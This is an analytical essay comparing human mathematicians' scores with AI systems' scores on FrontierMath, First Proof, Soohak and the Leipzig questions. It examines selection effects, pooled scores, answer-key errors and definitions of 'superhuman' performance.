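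Another option is to give the humans and the model the same budget. *More Bang for the Buck* converts pass@k into the number of problems solved for a given cost, which would suit this comparison. A FrontierMath team of five cost $750 before prizes. If one attempt by the model at all 23 problems cost $10 (an invented figure), $750 would pay for 75 attempts.

The exact price per attempt would have a limited effect, because the model's score levels off as attempts increase. GPT-5 gained 17 points from its first 31 extra runs, and Epoch AI expected fewer than four more points from any number of further runs. So if attempts are cheap, an equal-cost comparison measures one team's score against nearly all the problems the model could ever solve. This heavily favours the model, unless it also has to choose which of its 75 answers to submit.

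### Who picks the right answer?

Both the combined score and pass@k depend on an answer key. If one team submits the right number and seven submit wrong ones, the organisers count the problem as solved. A group of mathematicians without the key would have to work out which team to believe.

How hard it is to recognize a correct answer among several teams' results depends on the problem. In *The more the merrier?* (2018), Amir, Amir and colleagues tested 296 people online on two kinds of puzzle. One asked for a closed route that visits every point on a map once, and anyone can check a proposed route by following it. The other asked for a winning move in a strategy game, which is hard to check because the opponent has many possible replies. Just under a fifth of participants solved the hard version of each. Among those who failed, 88% accepted a correct route when shown one, but only 36% accepted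 a correct move.

Amir and colleagues used these rates to simulate groups that choose by majority. On the route puzzle, groups kept improving as they grew, but on the game they did best with 12 members and got worse beyond that, even though it became almost certain that someone had the right answer. In a simplified version of the model, where people who solve a problem always judge answers correctly, a formula gives the point at which adding members starts to hurt. With a solving rate of 19%, groups keep improving as they grow only if the people who failed judge answers correctly more than 38% of the time.

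FrontierMath problems differ in how easy their answers are to check. A computer can quickly check whether a polynomial has the required properties. But when the answer is a single large integer, the only way to check it may be to follow the argument or solve the problem again.

Models have the same difficulty. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition problems. The model produced the right answer at least once on 88% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only 45%. Choosing the most common answer had almost stopped improving accuracy by 64 attempts. When the answer a model is most likely to give is wrong, more attempts make that answer more certain to win the vote.

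The score from a vote among the eight FrontierMath teams would depend on how many teams solved each of the eight problems that at least one team got right. If four or five teams solved each problem, the right answer would nearly always win, because wrong answers to such problems seldom coincide, and the vote would score about 35%. If the correct answers were spread as unevenly as possible, the vote would be certain to get only four problems right, or 17%, which is less than the average team scored. Only one team would have solved each of the other four, and its answer would win only if no wrong answer had as many votes. The teams might therefore not have reached 35% if they had had to agree on their answers.

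### Does team size matter?

Neither the FrontierMath competition nor the Soohak test varied team size much, so their results don't show what a larger or smaller team would have scored. Extra members add person-hours and perhaps another field of expertise, but they can also catch their teammates' mistakes or help combine ideas that are useless separately.

There is some old evidence on how ideas combine. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, re-examined an experiment from about twenty years earlier, in which psychology students tried three mathematical puzzles. Groups of four succeeded in 53% of their attempts and individuals in 8%. Lorge and Solomon asked whether a group's advantage was simply that it was more likely to include one person who could solve the puzzle. If so, a group of four should succeed with probability 1 − (1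 − p)⁴, where p is the success rate of individuals:

| Puzzle | Individuals | Predicted for groups of four | Actual groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river | 14% | 46% | 60% |
| Three missionaries and three cannibals cross a river | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 10% | 33% | 40% |

The groups beat the prediction every time, but only the second result was too large to be easily explained by chance. There were only five groups, and two solved all three puzzles while two solved none.

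Lorge and Solomon proposed that a group can also solve a puzzle in stages, with different members supplying different steps. Suppose a problem has two steps and each person has a 30% chance of finding each one. One person working alone solves it 9% of the time. Four people who work separately and pool their final answers succeed 31% of the time. If they share each step as soon as someone finds it, they succeed 58% of the time.

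The members of a FrontierMath team could share steps, but the eight teams shared only final answers, after the competition. The combined score may therefore understate what all forty people could have done together. For example, if one team found the right reduction for a topology problem and another knew how to finish the calculation, the combined score would not count the problem as solved.

Later experiments found a benefit from having at least three people. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, gave 90 psychology students a code-breaking task in which each letter stands for a digit. Groups of three averaged 6.7 trials, compared with 8.5 for the best of three people working separately. Pairs did no better than the best of two. Only the groups of three seemed to benefit from a single member with strong mathematical skills, but that comparison included only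 four such groups. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) reports on the same type of task with groups of up to five. Groups of three, four and five all beat the best of the same number of individuals but didn't differ from one another.

The experiments can't show that the fourth and fifth members of a FrontierMath team were superfluous, because each group in the experiments worked on one short puzzle at a time and needed no specialist knowledge. A competition team could split up 23 problems, so its fifth member might have contributed by working alone on number theory while the others worked on something else.

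The Polymath projects come closer to research mathematics. Timothy Gowers started them in 2009 to find out whether many mathematicians could solve a research problem together by making small contributions to a public online discussion. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) studied five projects that led to peer-reviewed publications, with between 57 and 199 contributors each. In four of the five, the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 80% of the posts, which is roughly six to twenty people, or as many as in one to four competition teams.

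Occasional contributors still seem to have mattered. Gargiulo and colleagues found that the number of posts grew faster than the number of contributors, and that a single post by an occasional participant could change a project's direction. But the number of posts measures activity rather than mathematical progress, and a project may attract more people because it is going well. All five projects were also successes. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) describes others that stalled, although some of their ideas proved useful elsewhere.

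The closest match to a benchmark is the series of "mini-polymath" projects, in which open online groups worked on problems from that year's IMO. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) notes that participants could trust these problems, unlike open research problems, to be solvable without advanced knowledge. It classifies the 174 comments in the third project, some of which served mainly to keep the discussion friendly. These projects show that large groups can do mathematics together, but nobody had smaller groups attempt the same problem under the same conditions, so we can't tell how many more problems a large group solves than a team of five.

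## Does a problem-setter's own solution count as a human baseline?

A problem-setter's own solution does not count as a human baseline. Problem-setters contribute problems that they have already solved, so their score is perfect before any test begins. Their solutions show that people can solve these problems, but do not measure how many a mathematician would solve when given the set. In some of the best-known reports of mathematicians competing with AI, the problem-setters were the only human solvers. In 2025, mathematicians met in Berkeley to write problems that a model could not solve, and newspapers described the meeting as a battle. In 2026, the First Proof project gave AI systems problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research, and news outlets ran headlines saying that humans had won.

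### The Berkeley symposium

On May 17 and 18, 2025, seven weeks after the FrontierMath competition, about thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley, California. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* describes the event as a retreat to discuss AI's role in mathematics and finish a set of problems, which became part of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Epoch AI expected each participant to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues in nearby fields to make it harder for AI to solve. Judges would give an award for the best problem, based partly on how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI.

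According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the author of each problem that o4-mini could not solve would receive $7,500. The mathematicians worked in groups of six, and by the end of the weekend they had found ten problems that they could solve and the model could not.

The mathematicians and o4-mini never attempted the same unseen problems, though press accounts presented the meeting as a contest, with headlines such as Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* and Carroll's *30 Mathematicians Took on AI in a Battle for the Ages*. On the ten successful problems, the mathematicians had a perfect score and o4-mini had zero, because a problem counted as successful only if the mathematicians could solve it and o4-mini could not. The results therefore don't show that either side outperformed the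 other.

The event did test whether experts could find a model's weak points when they had two days and a strong financial incentive. They could, but it is unclear how hard this was, because Scientific American reports how many problems o4-mini failed to solve but not how many it solved. The model was fairly easy to beat if the mathematicians tried 20 problems to get their ten, but hard to beat if they tried 200.

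At the weekend event, Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and one of the judges, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level problem in number theory, and it produced a correct solution in about ten minutes. Scientific American said the model needed only minutes for work that would take an expert weeks or months, but nobody had timed an expert on these problems. Epoch had timed people that March on a set that included easier problems. In an afternoon, the average team solved nearly as many as o4-mini.

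### First Proof's three batches

The mathematicians who organise First Proof began with an informal trial in February 2026. *First Proof* (2026) presents ten questions from its authors' own research. The authors knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time, and anyone could try the questions with any AI system. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that some submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped.

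For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians for problems with a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. The mathematicians also had to write down in advance how difficult they thought their problem was. They tried their problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and none of the models solved any of the final ten. That screening probably lowered AI scores relative to human ones, as screening did for Soohak.

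Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, with no human help. Two or three expert referees then read each proof without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The editors combined these reports into one verdict, and either of the top two ratings counted as a pass.

The third batch followed in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the problems again came from mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages.

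| | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10, for $3,186 | 9 of 10, for $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model on its own | 5 of 10, for $117 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 of 10, for $36 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Other systems | 5 and 1 | 4, 3 and 0 |
| At least one system | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The problems' authors | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A team mainly from ETH Zurich built ProofCouncil, a harness (software that calls AI models many times and has them check one another's work). It relies mostly on OpenAI's models.

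ProofCouncil's June score is sometimes given as six or seven. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, attributes the uncertainty to answers close to the pass mark. Errors in OpenAI's service also prevented ProofCouncil from submitting anything for Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved without a harness. Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed it. First Proof later reported that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly in October than in June, which implies a June score of seven.

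The rise from June to October is hard to interpret because the grading also changed. In October, the referees scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution, and a system could lose marks for a wrong proof. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that 0.5 or more counted as correct. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the two batches into a single success rate, since both the problems and the scoring differed.

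### Why the authors always score ten out of ten

After the June results, Nature published Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026). Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (2026) followed a few days later. Both headlines treat the authors' ten solutions as a score that the AI systems failed to match.

The authors' 100% score on First Proof follows from the selection rule, since a problem was eligible only if its author had solved it. Suppose a mathematician works on five questions in a year, answers two, and submits one of those two to First Proof. The mathematician's success rate is 40% on the five questions but 100% in the benchmark.

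The ten solutions to the second batch also came from ten separate groups, about twenty mathematicians in all, and each group gets credit for the one problem it contributed. No other mathematician tried the set. The mathematicians who wrote the problem on random differential equations might have made no progress on the one about matroids, a topic in combinatorics, while every AI system had to attempt both.

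This resembles the combined score in the FrontierMath competition, except that First Proof counts only groups already known to have succeeded. If the authors' total is compared with anything, it should be the number of problems that at least one AI system solved, which was seven in June and ten in October. By that measure, the authors were ahead in June and tied with the AI systems in October. But unlike the authors, the AI systems had not seen the problems before.

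The method would be just as uninformative with the roles reversed. If the organisers collected ten theorems that GPT-6 Astra had already proved and gave ten mathematicians a day to prove them all, the model would start with a perfect score and the mathematicians could at best tie. The AI systems in First Proof are in the same position as those mathematicians.

A perfect human score also doesn't show what the people and the systems each proved. In Problem 3, non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is counted with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the counted weights total at least p with probability at least p. Its authors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that extending the proof to the full range where it might hold, p up to 1/3, could be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost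 40 years.

ProofCouncil missed the authors' main idea but found counterexamples for all values of p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. It also proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, in what seems to be a new result, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees passed its answer. They rejected two other systems' claims to have settled the whole range up to 1/3, because the proofs relied on false or unsupported lemmas. So neither the authors nor ProofCouncil fully answered the question as worded, but both count as having solved it.

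The human and AI solutions were also reviewed differently. An expert suggested by the problem's author checked each human solution before the test, and some authors revised theirs in response, whereas the AI systems had one attempt. But the referees were lenient about citations. Several AI solutions to Problem 2 reused wording and labels from an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem, without crediting the paper for the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human submission like that would have been flagged for plagiarism, but three systems passed. According to First Proof, the referees in October found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

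### How long the authors took

The notes that authors wrote before the second test are the closest First Proof comes to a measured human performance:

| Problem | The authors' account of time or difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Several days, but not weeks | 3 of 4 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | About four years, off and on, for a closely related conjecture | 3 of 4 |
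| 3. Discrete probability | No time given; needs a link to a distant conjecture | 1 of 4 |
| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5. Stochastic differential equations | Four to five weeks in total | 1 of 4 |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months, as part of a larger project | 2 of 3 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Three or four hours | 4 of 4 |
| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | No time given; within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 |
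| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | No time given; fairly short for anyone who knows a particular trick | 3 of 4 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |

There are usable estimates of how long the authors took on Problems 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Only Problem 7 would clearly have fitted into the 24 hours that the AI systems had, or into the four and a half hours of the FrontierMath competition. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed three of these five problems (1, 6 and 7). Under the systems' time limit, the authors might well have passed fewer of their own problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did.

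That conclusion is tentative because the estimates are rough and don't all measure the same thing. Larry Guth recalled spending two weeks on Problem 4 as a postdoc, or perhaps 27 hours of work. The months on Problem 6 went into a broader conjecture, so the part used in the benchmark may have taken much less time. Schwartz spent four years on the conjecture behind Problem 2, and the AI systems adapted its published proof. He expected a good graduate student who knew that proof to solve the new version fairly quickly.

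The problem-setters had also done work that the systems did not have to do. They had to find a question worth asking, and often had to work out which answer was true. Four of the ten problems gave the systems a correct statement to prove. By contrast, the problem-setters for Problem 7 spent two or three hours trying to prove something false before they looked for a counterexample and found one almost at once.

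The authors' solving times also predict the AI results poorly. No system solved Problem 4, which took Guth less than a week's working hours, while two systems produced essentially flawless proofs for Problem 6. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not clearly harder than the rest. She thought they tended to be further from the literature, either in their subject or in the ideas of the proof.

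### What the authors' solutions can show

When every AI system fails a First Proof problem, the failure is informative because a short proof exists, an expert has checked it, and at least one specialist found it when given enough time. A FrontierMath problem that nobody solves may contain an error. In June, all four systems failed First Proof Problems 4, 8 and 10, so Castelvecchi's headline was fair for those three problems and four systems.

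It was soon out of date. In September, Jiang and colleagues ran a newer harness called Ansatz on the same ten problems with web access turned off. Ansatz solved eight on the first pass, including Problems 8 and 10, with about six hours allowed per problem. It solved Problem 4 after another two hours, once its operators had made it reconsider its approach. It reached only a partial answer to Problem 3, even with more than an extra day. Ansatz's own verifier, an AI model, judged these proofs, so the standard was different from the referees'. But the results suggest that some of the authors' advantage in June came from having more time.

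A success shows that a system can prove, in a day and for a known price, something that took a specialist real effort. GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for the whole October batch, or about $5 per correct proof, while ProofCouncil cost about $210 per correct proof. METR values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour, so even $210 would pay for less than two hours of it.

First Proof provides much less evidence about a typical expert. The closest it comes to a second estimate of human solving time is a referee's comment on Problem 1. The problem-setters took several days to solve it, but the referee thought someone who knew certain recent papers well could have done so in a few hours. If the referee is right, the choice of expert could change the human time by a factor of ten.

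The referees of Problem 8 came closest to attempting a problem themselves. ProofCouncil's proof depended on a claim that it wrongly presented as known. The referees spent a lot of time thinking about the claim and had some ideas, but concluded that proving it would take substantial work. But their job was to grade solutions, and they had other submissions to read.

Some authors predicted that a good graduate student in the field could solve their problem. If they were right about Problems 8 and 10, such a student would have outperformed all four systems in June. But no student tried, and the authors' familiarity with their own problems may have led them to underestimate the difficulty. For example, the trick behind Problem 9 came from the doctoral work of one of its authors, John Lentfer, and other specialists may not have known it.

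## Have AI systems passed the human scores since 2025?

AI systems have almost certainly passed the human scores since 2025, although the date is unclear. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, above the 30–50% that Epoch AI had estimated for people a year earlier. But Epoch had just corrected or removed more than two-fifths of the problems, and nobody seems to have tested mathematicians on the new version.

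### Epoch's forecast

When Epoch AI published its human range in 2025, o4-mini had scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch thought it likely that "AIs will unambiguously exceed this threshold by the end of the year". Because the threshold was a range, exceeding it could mean passing 30%, about what Epoch's adjustment gives the average team, or 50%, about what it gives all eight teams combined. The word "unambiguously" suggests the higher figure.

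These are the main scores on the original problems:

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | just over 40% | 17% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* describes the 29% in the first row as a record, so no model had passed 30% by early October. AIGazine's *Gemini 3 Pro hits 38% on FrontierMath as Google takes lead* gives the next scores, which are 37.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 32.4% for GPT-5 and 31.0% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5 was already out in October, so its 32.4% probably comes from a new run after Epoch raised the token limit in November. GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 may have passed 30% slightly before Gemini 3 Pro, which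 Google released on November 18. But the standard error on 290 problems is almost three points, so only Gemini 3 Pro was clearly above 30%.

GPT-5.2 scored just above 40% at the end of 2025, according to AIGazine's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hits 40% score, dominates FrontierMath rankings*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026. Epoch AI's separate results for held-out and other problems imply 145 or 146 correct answers out of 290, so the model matched the top of the human range but did not clearly exceed it.

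On the scores available at the time, the weak forecast came true about six weeks before its deadline and the strong one failed. The strong forecast looks better if AI systems may pool their answers, as the eight teams did to reach the top of the range. By October 2025, Epoch's runs had together solved 57% of the problems, compared with an adjusted 52% for the teams, but the AI systems had far more than eight attempts.

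### Tier 4 on the original problems

Tier 4 scores rose faster. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set a Tier 4 record by solving five of the 48 private problems, so no earlier model can have solved more than four (8%). Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 19% corresponds to nine.

The jump to 15 came from GPT-5.2 Pro, which Epoch ran by hand on the ChatGPT website because of technical problems with its usual setup. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that no model had solved four of the 15 problems before. The model solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see, so OpenAI's access does not explain the result.

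The mathematicians who wrote the problems were mostly impressed by the solutions. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder version, which the model also solved. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, judged the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

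These shortcuts also affect the human side of the comparison. Epoch's statement that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks is based on estimates, and a problem's author presumably estimates the time needed with the method they know. A mathematician who found the same preprint might have needed much less time, but no one has timed a mathematician working that way.

### The June 2026 revision

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and planned to have people check them before releasing new scores.

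The final count was higher. On June 12 Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

When the benchmark launched in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 1 in 20, based on second reviews of a random sample. The benchmark's technical paper, by Elliot Glazer and colleagues (2024), suggests why that was too low. In a sample of 35 problems, reviewers found two wrong answers, which is about 1 in 20, but they also found six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. Counting those would have raised the rate to as much as 29%.

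A simple model shows how much such errors can lower a score. Suppose that a share e of the problems is faulty, that solvers never get credit for a faulty problem, and that faulty problems are otherwise as hard as sound ones. Then:

score on the faulty benchmark = (1 − e) × score on the corrected benchmark

The formula can be checked on models with scores on both versions. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* list revised scores for several older models, apparently including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro:

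| Model | Problems | Revised score | Original score predicted by the formula | Actual original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Tiers 1–3 | 36% | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tiers 1–3 | 74% | 42% | just over 40% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 20% | 12% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tier 4 | 46% | 29% | 17% (31% for the Pro version) |

The first three predictions are very close. The settings sometimes differed, particularly for o4-mini. GPT-5.2 on Tiers 1 to 3 is the best check, because Epoch first tested it after raising the limit. Its score rose by more than 30 points without any change in the model's ability.

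If the formula were exactly right, a perfect solver would have scored only 57% on the original Tiers 1 to 3. A model would have had to solve 87% of the sound problems to reach 50%, so the strong version of Epoch's forecast was much harder to meet than it seemed.

The true ceiling was probably a little higher. AI systems had together solved 57% of the original problems by October 2025, and they are unlikely to have solved every sound problem. It must therefore have been possible to get credit for some of the other problems before Epoch corrected them.

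The errors also cast doubt on the conclusion Epoch AI drew that month after GPT-5 failed 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems. Many of the ten may have had wrong answer keys, in which case more attempts could not have helped.

### Scores on the revised problems

The revised scores give a cleaner picture of progress, since these models all faced the corrected problems:

| Model's release | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
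|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 56% | 20% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 5% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 74% | 46% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 27% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% |

Anthropic's models went from 5% to 88% on Tier 4 in about seven months, and none of that rise comes from corrected answer keys. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch's figures for Claude Fable 5, while the 98% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI used the 41 private problems, 98% means the model missed one.

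Epoch now lists a best Tier 4 score of 100% without naming the model. Google's progress is harder to track than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Epoch lists no revised score for Gemini 3 Pro, which led in November 2025.

Epoch built Tier 4 to be much harder for people than Tiers 1 to 3, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse on it. Claude Fable 5 did as well on Tier 4 as on the lower tiers, so for the strongest models the tiers no longer separate easy problems from hard ones.

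### What wrong answer keys do to the human scores

The teams in the 2025 competition worked on the original problems, so a team that correctly solved a problem whose answer key was wrong got no credit for it. Epoch AI does not appear to have published which of the 23 competition problems had errors, or to have recalculated the human scores. Its change log gives only totals, and it does not mention a human baseline on its current Tier 4 page.

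The results offer a clue about where any errors were. At least one team matched the official answer on eight problems, and FrontierMath answers are supposed to be almost impossible to guess, so those eight keys were probably right. Most of the errors would then be among the 15 problems that nobody solved. Removing faulty problems from that group would raise every score:

| Faulty problems removed | Average team | o4-mini | At least one team |
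|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 22% | 35% |
| 5 | 24% | 28% | 44% |
| 10 | 34% | 38% | 62% |

The error rate in Tiers 1 to 3 would predict about ten. Even then, the order stays the same, because nobody had received credit for the removed problems. Only marking the old answers against corrected keys could change it. Epoch could do this with little effort if it kept the teams' submissions, but the old answers are of no use for questions that Epoch rewrote.

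Faulty problems also took up people's time. If a team had divided its 22.5 person-hours equally among the 23 problems, it would have spent almost ten hours on ten faulty ones. The model attempted each problem separately, so the faulty ones didn't affect its work on the others.

Other effects are harder to predict. A solver who makes the same mistake as the problem's author gets credit for a wrong answer, and it isn't clear whether people or models do this more often. One Tier 4 author thought models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. If an author had made the same assumption, the models' answer would have been marked right and a more careful mathematician's marked wrong.

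An AI-assisted review may also miss errors of that kind. Reviewers have an obvious reason to recheck a problem when several strong models disagree with the answer key, but not when the models and the key share a mistake. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, the 2026 collection of 100 research questions, Stump and colleagues report that contributors corrected four answers during the later rounds of testing, three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Questions that no model had solved also went back to their authors for another review. These corrections were presumably justified, but checking the models' failures more closely than their successes tends to raise their scores.

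### Comparing 2025 people with 2026 models

Claude Fable 5's 87% is not directly comparable with the teams' 19% or 35%. The model answered corrected questions from the whole of Tiers 1 to 3, at maximum reasoning effort and with up to a million tokens for each, while the teams had an afternoon to answer 23 selected questions, some of which may have been faulty.

Epoch's 30–50% range deals with the selection, if not very reliably, but not with the errors. How to adjust it depends on how many of the competition problems were faulty:

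| Error rate in the competition set | Human range on the revised problems | First listed model above the bottom | First listed model at or above the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in Tiers 1–3 | 52–87% | GPT-5 Pro (56%) | Claude Fable 5 (87%) |
| No errors | 30–50% | o4-mini (36%) | GPT-5 Pro (56%) |

The first row divides Epoch's range by 0.57, the share of sound problems. By that measure, the models would have caught up with the top of the human range only in the first half of 2026, since GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the original problems in March leads to much the same conclusion. In the second row, the models had passed the top of the range by October 2025, and Epoch's strong forecast was right, although the benchmark's faults obscured this at the time.

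The evidence slightly favors the second row. o4-mini's revised score is close to the 37% that Epoch's reweighting predicted, which would be surprising if the competition set had been as full of errors as the rest. But this comparison covers only one model, tested at different settings.

People are not clearly ahead of the latest models in either row. Teams like those of 2025 would have to beat even their most generously adjusted score to get above 87% on the revised problems. Specialists with a week for each problem might do so, but the competition did not test them.

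### The Leipzig questions

AI scores have risen just as quickly on a newer set of questions. Forty-nine mathematicians wrote the 100 Leipzig questions between April 1 and May 15, 2026, most of them at a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. Each question needed a single answer that was hard to guess, and its solution could not rely on unpublished work. Contributors could submit a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly. Soohak's filter was stricter and required every large open model on its panel to fail.

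In May the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single attempt. When the organisers tested newer models in September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 41. Together, the September models solved all but four questions, and earlier models had already solved three of those, leaving one that no model has solved.

Better mathematical ability explains only part of the rise from 44 to 91. In the first test, in May, the models could not search the web or run code. In September, they could all search the web, and all but one could run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with a code interpreter and 68 without one, though the run without it used a slightly lower effort setting. The questions, but not their answers, had also been public since June, and some of the papers behind them had since appeared. Stump and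 colleagues expect future models to improve on the collection for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

Repeated attempts still mattered. In May, weaker models with 20 attempts each had already solved two of the four questions that no model solved in September.

The collection has no human baseline. Contributors had to know the answers to their own questions, but that is no better a measure of human performance than the First Proof authors' perfect score. On the last day of the workshop, participants also tried to solve one another's questions. Stump and colleagues don't report times or scores, which could have shown how well mathematicians do on questions from neighbouring fields.

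No one seems to have run a timed human test on Tier 4 or on the revised Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, which lists the organisation's work up to September 2026, includes no new human baseline. Epoch has moved on to unsolved mathematics. Its latest benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so the human score starts at zero. AI systems have to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget.

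## What would "superhuman" mean on these benchmarks?

"Superhuman" could mean anything from beating an average team of mathematicians in an afternoon to solving a problem that every mathematician has failed to solve. In 2025 Epoch AI used a standard between these two. It concluded that AI systems were not yet "unambiguously superhuman" on FrontierMath, because o4-mini had beaten the average team but not the combined score of all eight teams. By late 2026 AI systems had solved some problems that no person had, but nobody seems to have tested them against specialists who had several days for each problem.

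### Five standards

| A system is superhuman if it beats | Data needed | What existing data show |
|---|---|---|
| The average team | Several teams and the system on the same problems | o4-mini led by 22% to 19% on FrontierMath, within the margin of error |
| The best team | The same, with many more teams | o4-mini lost by 22% to 26%; Gemini-3-Pro won by 61% to 38% on Soohak |
| The combined score | Every team's result on every problem | o4-mini lost by 22% to 35%; Gemini-3-Pro won by 61% to 51% |
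| A specialist in each problem's field, with days to work | Timed attempts by specialists who did not write the problems | No such test; the First Proof authors' recollections come closest |
| The whole mathematical community | Problems that nobody has solved | AI systems solved several in 2026, some with expert guidance |

Roughly half of all teams beat the average, so a model that does the same is only competitive with people.

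The best team's score depends on how many teams enter. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by ranking AI systems against everyone who has the relevant skill. On its scale, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms 100% of people. The paper puts Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only in the 99th-percentile class and keeps "superhuman" for later programs such as Stockfish, so one victory over the best available opponent is apparently not enough to make a system superhuman.

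Five or eight teams can't place a model near the top of this scale. Suppose that the teams are a random sample of all similar teams, and that a model can beat a share q of them. The chance that it beats all n teams in the sample is qⁿ. Setting qⁿ = 0.05 gives the lowest share that is compatible with a clean sweep at 95% confidence:

| Teams in the test, all beaten by the model | Share of similar teams it can beat, at least |
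|---|---|
| 5 (as on Soohak) | 55% |
| 8 (as in the FrontierMath competition) | 69% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

Gemini-3-Pro's win over all five human teams on Soohak therefore supports a rating of "competent" at most. Even that is generous, because Son and colleagues chose the teams to be different from one another instead of drawing them at random. A test with 299 teams of five would cost about $224,000 at Epoch's rate of $150 per person.

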